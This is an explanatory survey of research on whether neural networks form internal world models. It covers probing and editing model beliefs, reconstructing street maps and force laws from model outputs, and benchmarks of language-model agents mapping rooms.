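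Brodjian and colleagues propose a different explanation for Rayworld. When they passed the belief after each block directly to the output layer, the output was a rough version of the next frame after block 3 and most of the frame after block 5. The inverse map also began to work well at about block 3. The model therefore seems to shift the recent frames and gradually refine a picture of the next one, without first representing where the discs are. The inverse map succeeds by writing an approximation of this unfinished picture.

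This makes the inverse map's success weaker evidence about the model than it may appear. The map has learned to convert positions into something close to a picture, so the model does not have to. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw the next frame directly from the simulator's state, scored +0.61 without using the model, compared with +0.59 for the inverse map. The inverse map's result shows that positions can control the model, but the model may never have represented them as positions.

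The inverse map was not simply reproducing its training examples, because averaging the beliefs from the ten most similar training states scored only +0.33. When Brodjian and colleagues instead ran the model on the complete history of the edited world and copied its belief into the original run, the score was +0.91. So the map had captured only part of what the model could use.

Steering improved when the probe described the discs as the observer sees them. Brodjian and colleagues replaced exact coordinates with categories for how many rays a disc covers and where those rays lie. With five rays, linear steering rose from +0.14 to +0.51 and gradient steering from −0.10 to +0.60. Evenly spaced categories, tested with eight rays, also improved gradient steering, but by less. This fits the idea that the model tracks the picture rather than the discs' locations on the floor.

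### Training a model to keep a more general state

If the model can predict each frame without working out where the discs are, a harder prediction task might force it to. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by drawing each frame from a different viewpoint. The model had to form its belief before receiving the next viewpoint, then predict the frame using only that belief and the viewpoint. A partly drawn frame would no longer be enough, because the same belief had to work for every possible viewpoint.

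With eight rays, the score for linear steering of the exact positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55, and the score for gradient steering rose from −0.07 to +0.42. Both now counted as successful. When the model could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the scores fell to −0.79 and −0.61. Successful steering therefore required both different viewpoints and a model that had to form its belief before receiving the viewpoint.

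The improvement was much smaller with 128 rays, where the scores reached only +0.20 and +0.14. An earlier version, in which the model always predicted views from the same five viewpoints, had made the positions easier to decode, but steering still failed.

### Edits that last through a rollout

Brodjian and colleagues scored only the first prediction after an edit. A world model used for planning has to keep predicting the altered world for many steps, which is difficult for transformers because they can attend to the original history at each step. In one set of 32 Rayworld tests, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the first frame and −0.63 on the next, when the model had largely returned the disc to its old path. To make the edit last, Brodjian and colleagues had to rewrite the earlier frames to agree with it.

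A recurrent network carries its belief forward, so an edit to that belief has a better chance of lasting. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this with two discs that can collide. They edited the model's belief, which had 192 numbers, once to change one disc's velocity, and the model then made 12 predictions without new observations. A useful edit had to change the later path, including any collisions, without changing variables that the new velocity should not affect.

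Liu and Chen compared the model's beliefs in ordinary and altered trajectories to find the directions in which they differed most. Four directions were enough:

z* = z + U₄c,

where the columns of U₄ are the four directions and c contains four numbers calculated from the current state and the requested change in velocity. Edits with only one or two directions failed the test.

They repeated the procedure on three newly trained models. An edit had to pass all the criteria in at least 80 percent of cases, both with and without collisions. Two of the models met this requirement. The third met it with collisions (97.3 percent) but not without them (71.1 percent). Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, as did edits aimed at the wrong disc. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the decoded state than merely showing that its prediction changes when the belief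 is edited.

Liu and Chen's controls mattered even more for edits to position. Without them, the intended edit would have looked like a success, because it passed the basic rollout test in all three development models. But a random edit and no edit also passed, probably because the position shifts were too small for the test to detect a failure.

The model's dynamics carry most of an edit to the four directions into other directions, so the four do not form a separate store for velocity. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the edits through the rollout and found that after one step only 0.8 to 13.7 percent of the change, measured by squared length, still lay in the original directions. When they calculated where the model's own dynamics would carry those directions, the resulting four contained 86.9 to 97.4 percent of the change. A researcher who checked only the original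 directions might conclude that the edit had disappeared while it was still altering the predictions.

The training data made this model easier to edit than most. The data included pairs of examples in which the same history continued with different velocities, and the researchers used these pairs to find the four directions. Brodjian and colleagues used no altered examples. The successful rollout therefore shows that a small edit can redirect a model for many steps, but not that ordinary training will produce a model that can be edited this way.

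### Removing information instead of changing it

Another way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether the model does worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. They trained a linear classifier to recover a grammatical property, then removed the direction it used from BERT's internal vectors. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is

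h′ = h − (w · h)w.

They repeated this with new classifiers until none could recover the property better than always guessing the most common answer would. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
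|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so the predictions depended on that information. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing this information did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT needed the information.

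The result for phrases applies only to the final vectors, just before BERT predicts a word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used this information. The input in these tests also included the word BERT had to predict. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent.

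The loss for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing as many at random was almost as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with more precise methods that removed only 41 directions. Accuracy fell to 79.5 percent with one method and 86.8 percent with the other, compared with about 94 percent after random removals. BERT did use the information, but most of the original drop came from removing other information along with it.

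Removing information about a disc's position is a less specific test than editing it. Removal can show that a model needs the information to predict accurately, but an edit can also show whether the predicted disc moves to the correct new place.

### What a failed edit leaves open

An edit can fail even when the model uses the variable, as happened in the adjacent version of Othello without flips. An inverse map trained on positions from whole games scored −0.03, but one trained only on positions after 20 moves scored +0.86 on those positions. The second map also worked at nearby steps when the same player was about to move, but failed when it was the other player's turn. The model could respond to an altered disc, but the edit needed to alter it depended on the point in the game.

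The result can also depend on the layer. In standard Othello, the inverse map scored +0.81 after block 5 but only +0.16 after block 8. After block 8 it also made the overall prediction much worse, although the board was slightly easier to decode there. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) had already reported that edits failed in Othello-GPT's last layers, where linear probes were close to their best.

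Brodjian and colleagues found out why by preventing the later blocks from attending to earlier moves. Doing this from block 7 onwards hardly affected the predictions, but starting at block 5 made them clearly worse. By about block 5, the model had gathered what it needed from the history and was starting to compute the legal moves. An edit in the last layer changes a record of the board after the model has finished using it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that one layer may be enough to read a world model, but controlling it may require changes in several.

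Removing information can fail as a test for similar reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that unchanged performance does not prove that a model ignored the information, because the model may have another copy or another way to reach the same answer. Nanda and colleagues found signs of another route in Othello-GPT. Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where a probe could recover the full board. Edits to the board still worked in those positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model was probably using both routes.

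## Street maps and force laws reconstructed from a model's outputs

Probing and editing require access to a network's internal vectors, but another approach uses only the model's outputs. For example, if a model gives directions through a city, a researcher can draw the streets that would have to exist for those directions to work, then compare them with the real map.

### Near-perfect directions in Manhattan

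Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reconstructed street maps from the outputs of transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and calculated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west, without naming the intersections along the way.

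The researchers trained one model on shortest routes, another on random walks, and a third on routes that were shortest after street lengths had been varied to imitate traffic. Given new pairs of start and destination, all three produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time. Ninety-seven percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

The models also did well on the usual checks. Their most likely next turn was legal almost 100 percent of the time. A linear probe recovered the current intersection with 91 to 99 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for an untrained network.

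### Testing longer continuations

A legal next turn is weak evidence of a correct map, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. In their setting, the state is the current intersection and the destination, since nothing else affects which directions are valid from then on.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a cut-off, here 1 percent. The same-state test takes two histories that end in the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so the model should accept each continuation after both histories or after neither. The different-state test takes two histories that end in different states. Some continuations are valid only after the first, and the test measures how many of these the model accepts only after the first.

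A small version of a game that Vafa and colleagues describe shows how the tests work. Two columns have room for three discs each, and players drop discs until both are full. A move is a column number, and the state is the number of discs in each column.

The histories 1-2 and 2-1 both leave one disc in each column, so they allow the same continuations. The history 1-1 leads to a different state, but the next disc can go in either column, as it can after 1-2, so telling these two states apart takes at least two more moves. The continuation 1-1 is legal after 1-2, where it fills column 1, but not after 1-1, where column 1 has room for only one more disc. Six continuations are legal after 1-2 but first become illegal after 1-1 at their last move: 1-1, 1-2-1, 2-1-1, 1-2-2-1, 2-1-2-1 and 2-2-1-1.

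A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/2 contains no information about the board. Because it treats all histories alike, it passes the same-state test but scores 0 out of 6 on the different-state test. On a board with seven columns of 1,000 places each, it would still predict a legal next move in more than 99 percent of states.

The Manhattan models scored as follows.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Same-state test | Different-state test |
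|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The current intersection was therefore decodable from all three models, but their predictions did not depend on it consistently.

The models may be better than their same-state scores suggest, because the test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted a single disagreement as failure. If disagreements were independent, a model that was consistent on 97.7 percent of continuations would fail half the pairs. On continuations of one turn, the random-walk model scored 100 percent.

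The cut-off also matters, since probabilities of 0.9 and 1.1 percent count as a disagreement. Vafa and colleagues also tried other cut-offs and acceptance rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls these parameters sensitive and avoids them by testing models with adversarial sequences, chosen to provoke errors.

### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues used a model to generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of start and destination, then traced the routes turn by turn to draw the map they implied. If the real map had a street in the stated direction, their algorithm drew it. Otherwise, it added a street to whichever nearby intersection let it follow the remaining directions furthest. This method is lenient toward the model, because it adds a false street only when the directions do not fit the real ones.

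The map from the random-walk model still had streets that could not exist. Some were labelled "north-west" but led east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. About a fifth of the routes used to build this map were invalid, a higher share than in the earlier test, because the randomly chosen pairs of start and end points differed from those in training.

Random errors alone probably would not have produced such a map. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes, making the same share faulty as in the model's output, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The number of errors in each faulty route was not necessarily the same, however. The map reconstructed from the model's directions is also only one of those that fit them. The model may have no fixed map, since its directions at an intersection can vary with the route taken to get there.

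### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models could recover from detours. At each turn, with a certain probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
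| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of 40-turn routes would include at least one. A single detour was therefore probably enough, in many cases, to make the shortest-route model fail.

Detours hardly reduced the random-walk model's performance, although its map was the one with impossible streets. An incoherent map therefore does not always lead to failure on detours. In this experiment, resistance to detours coincided with a high score on the different-state test. But random walks resemble routes with detours, so the model may just have had more relevant training data.

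The same pattern appeared in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two models from Li and colleagues' study, one trained on randomly generated games and the other on championship games. The random-game model scored 0.98 on the same-state test and 1.00 on the different-state test, while the championship model scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves with random legal ones, the random-game model still completed 97 percent of games legally, but the championship model completed only 5 percent. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games include little of what the rules allow.

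### Accurate orbits and a wrong force law

A model can also predict well without having learned the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

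Such accuracy does not require Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler had already described the orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to output the force on a planet. If the network already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough.

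The researchers gave the model the true force at 1 percent of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the model's predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance. As a control, the researchers used a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

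The strange formulas may not be laws that the transformer follows, because symbolic regression outputs its best formula even when the data contain little pattern. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which was at most 0.001 in the simulations, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is practically constant at 0.54. It is safer to conclude only that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a more general test that did not depend on force. They fine-tuned separate copies of the transformer on 100 small tasks, each with a different output calculated from the planets' true state. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

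### Objections to the orbit study

The control had an advantage because it received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, the planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. So even the exact belief would leave the planet's mass uncertain, and the size of the force depends on that mass.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses do not change during an orbit, so only the distance should then have affected the remaining values. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, recording positions relative to the centre of mass. In these coordinates, the lighter body has a proportionally larger orbit, so comparing the two orbits reveals the ratio of the masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

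In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer did not learn the force, but they attribute this to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map of space cannot calculate distances, let alone forces. They acknowledge that the network might store positions nonlinearly, and its accurate orbits suggest that it had more precise information about positions than the probe recovered.

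In a one-dimensional test, they found that the probe's error depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Reducing the number of bins from 1,024 to 128 would therefore make the error about 16 times smaller. A network can also receive the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. This worked less well than bins for Vafa and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues found it worked better once they added noise to the past positions during training.

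They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives a planet's next position approximately as

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³,

where r is now the position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. A model that calculates the sun's pull needs only the last two positions, while fitting an ellipse is easier with a long history. Liu and colleagues report that transformers with a long history fitted ellipses and that those with a short one developed internal representations of Newton's force.

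So transformers do not always fail this way. But GM was always 1 in Liu and colleagues' simplified orbits, so the network did not have to infer how the force depends on mass.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit transformer a "foundation model", which usually means a large model with many uses. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this test is weak evidence about current models.

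Adaptation to small new tasks may not measure everything a model has learned. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned models on a few examples. They measured how consistently a model gave the same label to histories leading to the same board, and how well it separated different boards. A trained transformer scored 0.70 on consistency and 0.62 on separation, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both learned to tell which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 95.6 percent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4 percent, so training had taught the network something useful about the board that the two scores did not measure.

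In another Othello test, a model fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. This suggests that the model had learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was its original task.

### Transition probabilities from an agent's choices

Performance guarantees an accurate model only under stronger conditions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and does not choose at random. For every goal made up of at most n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For the estimate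 P̂ of a transition probability P, the error bound for an optimal agent then grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − δ):

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In this procedure, the researcher offers the agent a series of choices and looks for the point at which its preference changes. Suppose a robot's push opens a jammed door with probability 0.3, and the researcher wants to recover this number. The robot must push the door ten times, and the door is closed again before each push. The robot can aim for at most k successes or for more than k, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen.

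| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

The best choice changes at k = 3, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other. This allows a mistake at k = 2 or k = 3, so the change could come anywhere from 2 to 4, giving an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4. Ten attempts correspond to 21 sub-goals, for which the formula allows an error of 0.14 with δ = 0 and 0.20 with δ = 0.5.

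Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that the transition probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices, but it doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. If an agent has a good model but plans badly, the procedure can miss knowledge that a probe would find.

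If an agent instead acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that consistently acted as if the door opened half the time would yield an estimate near 0.5. The difference between that estimate and the true value of 0.3 would be an error in the robot's model, not in the reconstruction.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

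Cifuentes's extension to agents that choose at random holds only if δ is below 1/2. An agent that flips a coin between the two options in each question has, on average, at least half the best possible chance of success, so it would meet the requirement at δ = 1/2 without having learned anything about the door.

With N attempts, the bound becomes

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)].

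The same bound holds if the agent only partly observes the state, even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can never tell where it is, but it only has to know which option is more likely and choose it with its first action. It can then act at random, because the goals concern the true states and have no deadline. It will eventually make all ten attempts at the door, without knowing when it has made them or whether it has succeeded.

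The result therefore concerns the agent's model of how the environment changes, not its belief about the current state, while Nayebi's betting argument concerns what an agent must remember. Cifuentes also notes that the extended theorem fails if the goals refer only to observations. If every state looks the same, an agent can do as well as possible on such goals without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also invalidate the result, because random movement would no longer be the best strategy.

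For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes found a simpler set of questions. The robot chooses between opening the door on one attempt and failing on m attempts in a row. Three failures in a row have probability 0.7³ = 0.343, higher than the 0.3 probability of a single success, but four have probability 0.240. An optimal robot therefore chooses the failures at m = 3 and the single success at m = 4. These two choices alone put P between about 0.276 and 0.318. With more such questions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

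### Competence on which goals?

The theorem is consistent with the impossible streets in the reconstructed map of Manhattan. On a street map, each turn leads to one definite intersection, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, the error bound is zero, and an agent that met the theorem's conditions would yield a perfect map. The taxi models were competent at a much narrower set of goals, and the shortest-route model failed when detours took it outside that set. Good performance limits the errors in an agent's implied model only for the goals the agent is competent at. Similarly, Freeman and colleagues' cart-pole model could be wrong where errors barely reduced the reward.

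A model can also capture the transition probabilities without capturing the law behind them. For undisturbed orbits, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force predict the same next position, so correct predictions cannot show which a model has learned. Zhu notes that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and predicting these orbits did not require force. Force would matter to an agent that had to push a planet into a new orbit, because the old ellipse would no longer predict the planet's path.

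## Language-model agents asked to draw the map

When an agent runs on a language model, a researcher can interrupt its exploration, ask it to write down a map of where everything is, and compare the answer with the simulator's record. This doesn't require a decoder for the agent's internal vectors, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. But the map is text the model generates on request, and it may differ from what the agent uses to choose its actions.

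### Three rooms and two maps

In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents explore three connected rooms, each 6 by 6 cells with four objects. The agent knows the number of rooms and the names of the objects, but not where the objects are. It can go to an object in view, turn, or observe the 90 degrees in front of it. It decides when to stop, with a limit of 20 steps.

Every layout has a text version and a vision version. In the text version, each observation is a description such as "chair, front-left, near", where "near" means up to two cells away. In the vision version, it is a rendered image. Since the text gives the rough position of each object, extra errors in the vision version suggest that the model has trouble perceiving those positions in images.

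At each step, the researchers ask for two maps in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The local map covers the objects now in view, relative to the agent's current position. The global map covers everything seen so far, relative to the starting position. The position score for a map is

(K / N) · e^(−RMSE / L),

where K is the number of objects on the map, N is the true number, RMSE is the typical position error and L is the typical distance of the objects from the origin. If a model maps 9 of 12 objects with an error of L/2, it scores 0.75 × 0.61, or about 0.45. A model that maps all 12 with an error of 0.79L gets the same score, so a low score can mean missing objects or misplaced ones.

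Zhang and colleagues tested six models available in early 2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL and, in the text version only, InternVL-3.5. They report detailed map scores for the best two.

### Failures of perception and failures of memory

The scores test different stages of map-making:

- Perception compares the local map with the truth, counting only objects that have just come into view for the first time.
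- Final map compares the last global map with the truth.
- Stability is how often an object seen earlier is placed no worse than on the previous map.
- Self-tracking measures the agent's estimate of its own position and heading, inferred from the global map.
- Unseen areas tests whether the agent can pick out the points on an empty floor plan that it has not yet observed. The score is F1, which combines the share of its picks that are right with the share of unseen points it finds.

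| Score (%) | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, vision | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, position | 86.8 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 |
| Perception, facing | 100 | 33.5 | 99.9 | 43.8 |
| Final map, position | 75.1 | 42.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 |
| Final map, facing | 91.0 | 20.2 | 92.5 | 32.2 |
| Stability, position | 67.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Self-tracking, position | 86.7 | 64.7 | 85.2 | 73.9 |
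| Self-tracking, heading | 98.0 | 93.3 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| Unseen areas | 64.5 | 53.7 | 79.2 | 70.2 |

The errors about which way objects face come mainly from misperceiving images. Both models almost always reported the direction correctly when the text gave it, but did little better than chance (25 percent) when they had to judge it from an image.

GPT-5.2 placed new objects fairly accurately on its local maps, but the positions on its final maps were much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overwrites correct positions with wrong ones as it goes on. Some of the loss could also come from errors in tracking its own position, since an agent that misjudges where it is will put a correctly perceived chair in the wrong place on the global map.

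The stability score is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. Suppose a model is uncertain about a chair and its belief never changes, but it draws a new guess from that belief for every map. By symmetry, the later guess will be no worse than the earlier one at least half the time. GPT-5.2's 56.4 percent is close to that level, and both models ran at a setting that makes their outputs partly random. Asking for several maps at the same step would show how much of the variation is random.

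The scores for unseen areas also need a baseline. If half the points were unseen, an agent that picked every point would score 67 percent, more than GPT-5.2 did in either version.

Poor exploration explains some of the remaining errors. GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door before it had finished looking round the room. When the researchers instead gave it observations collected by a simple program, its average score on nine kinds of spatial question in the vision version rose from 46.0 to 57.1 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 57.3 to 60.5 percent.

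### What newer models lose

In *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026) distinguish objects that an agent never records from those it records and later loses. Their agents explore simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools during an evacuation alarm, then choose the safest room for people to gather in. In one condition, a program stores the agent's map and shows it to the agent at every step. In the other, the agent has only the conversation so far, and the researchers ask it for a complete map every ten steps.

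Eight of the eleven models have publicly available weights, and seven of these ran both with and without the stored map. Without it, the share of seen objects on their final maps fell from 56 to 29 percent on average. Of the 27 points lost, 15 came from objects that never appeared correctly on any map and 12 from objects that appeared and then dropped out. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon kept 97 percent of the objects it had recorded correctly, GPT-6 Sol 85 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 76 percent. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for the last two, which may have lowered their scores.

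*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on photographs from 72 real indoor scenes. An agent can take up to 40 steps, but it keeps only the starting image, the eight most recent images and a written record of its movements. On questions about distances and directions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 68.7 percent. When the researchers instead showed the models all the views along the shortest route that revealed the necessary objects, their scores rose to 85.6 and 89.7 percent.

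Liu and colleagues also asked two of the models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, where each object was at the end of the exploration.

| Status of the object | Terra gave a position | Terra's median error | Haiku gave a position | Haiku's median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, image still available | 91.4% | 0.42 m | 90.8% | 0.50 m |
| Seen, image removed | 14.6% | 1.42 m | 47.2% | 2.06 m |
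| Never seen | 18.3% | 1.93 m | 29.7% | 2.39 m |

The objects that the agents never saw provide something close to a belief-blind baseline. Terra gave positions for these slightly more often than for objects whose images the researchers had removed. The positions it gave for the removed objects were somewhat more accurate, but it gave only about 25.

When the relevant images were no longer available, Terra's score on the spatial questions fell from 0.776 to 0.258, mainly because it declined to answer. Opus's score fell only from 0.872 to 0.832. Liu and colleagues did not ask Opus for a map, so it is unclear how it retained the information.

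### Objects moved after exploration

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models revise their maps. After an agent had explored the rooms, they moved or turned four objects and sent the agent back to find out what had changed. In the text version, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both identified the changes almost perfectly. In the vision version, GPT-5.2's F1 score was 68.0 percent for moved objects and 14.3 percent for turned ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 82.5 and 23.9 percent. GPT-5.2 also kept exploring for an average of 6.2 steps after it had seen the last changed object.

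The researchers call a tendency to keep the old belief after seeing the change "belief inertia". For a moved object, they measure it as

inertia = cos θ · e^(−d² / 2σ²).

Here d is the distance between the model's old and new estimates, and σ is the model's typical error on objects that did not move. θ is the angle at the object's true new position between the directions to the old and new estimates. Inertia is high if the new estimate is wrong in the direction of the old one and still close to it. In the vision version, average inertia was 0.347 for GPT-5.2 and 0.144 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.125 and 0.057 in the text version.

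Zhang and colleagues expect average inertia to be near zero if the model has no bias towards the old position, but this holds only when objects move far compared with σ. Suppose a chair moves from 0 to 4 along a line, σ is 2, and the model had the old position right. Its inertia is 0.61 if its new estimate is 2, and −0.01 if its new estimate is 6. A model that gives these two answers equally often has no bias towards the old position, yet its average inertia is 0.30. Unbiased errors could therefore account for some of GPT-5.2's inertia of 0.347.

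For a turned object, inertia is how often the model still reports the old direction. In the vision version, this was 68.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures concern objects that turned, although the Stanford AI Lab summary of the study presents the 68.9 percent as a failure to update after seeing objects in new locations. Both models were poor at seeing which way an object faced, so they may have repeated the old direction because they missed the turn. In the text version, where they could not miss it, inertia was 5.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and 7.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

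### Beliefs read from yes-or-no questions

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) found belief inertia in agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described entirely in text. An agent might read that there is a knife on the table, then write that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 cases in which agents overlooked an observation in this way. The agents ran on small language models, which the researchers had trained either to imitate expert examples or to earn reward.

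To estimate what an agent believed, they added a question such as "Is there a knife on the table?" to its history. They then read the scores, called logits, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, rather than using its written answer. The difference between these scores is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

A model may lean towards one answer because of how the question is worded. To correct for this, the researchers asked the same question with no history and subtracted the result:

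corrected belief = (yes − no, with history) − (yes − no, without history).

Suppose the model, without any history, gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 4, a difference of −3. With the history, the scores are 2 and 3, a difference of −1. The corrected belief is −1 − (−3) = +2, so the history has multiplied the odds of "yes" by e², or about 7.4. If the knife is on the table, the method counts this as a correct belief, even though the model still gives "yes" only about a 27 percent chance against "no".

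The corrected value therefore measures how far the history has moved the answer. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing some evidence are the log odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence, so the subtraction leaves only the weight of the evidence. This correction is right if the original lean came from the wording, but it removes part of the belief if the lean came from real knowledge, such as that people rarely keep knives in the bathroom.

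In the 100 cases, the corrected belief was near zero before the agent's last action. After the action, but before its result appeared, the belief was strongly wrong. The new observation improved it only slightly, and on average it stayed wrong. When the researchers kept only the last two turns of the history, 95 percent of the cases still showed inertia, so a long, crowded history was not the main cause. They had selected these cases because the agents overlooked something, so the results do not show how common inertia is.

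In a separate check on 100 cases, Wang and colleagues found that the answer to the question agreed with the agent's next written thought 96 percent of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92 percent when it implied "yes". When they added a description of the true state to the history, the mistaken beliefs became correct and the agents completed more tasks. This shows that the agents could use the information when it was stated plainly. But the description may also have contained facts that the agents had not yet observed, so the improvement doesn't prove that the mistaken beliefs alone caused the failures.

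### A map made on request

A language model can look back at the whole conversation, so it may work out the map only when asked, or write what a human reader would conclude. A correct map shows that the model can reconstruct the rooms from its history, but not that it had done so before the question.

If the map stays in the conversation, the agent can consult it later, so asking for it may improve the agent's memory. La Malfa and colleagues avoid this by asking for each map in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, so the agent continues without seeing the request or the map.

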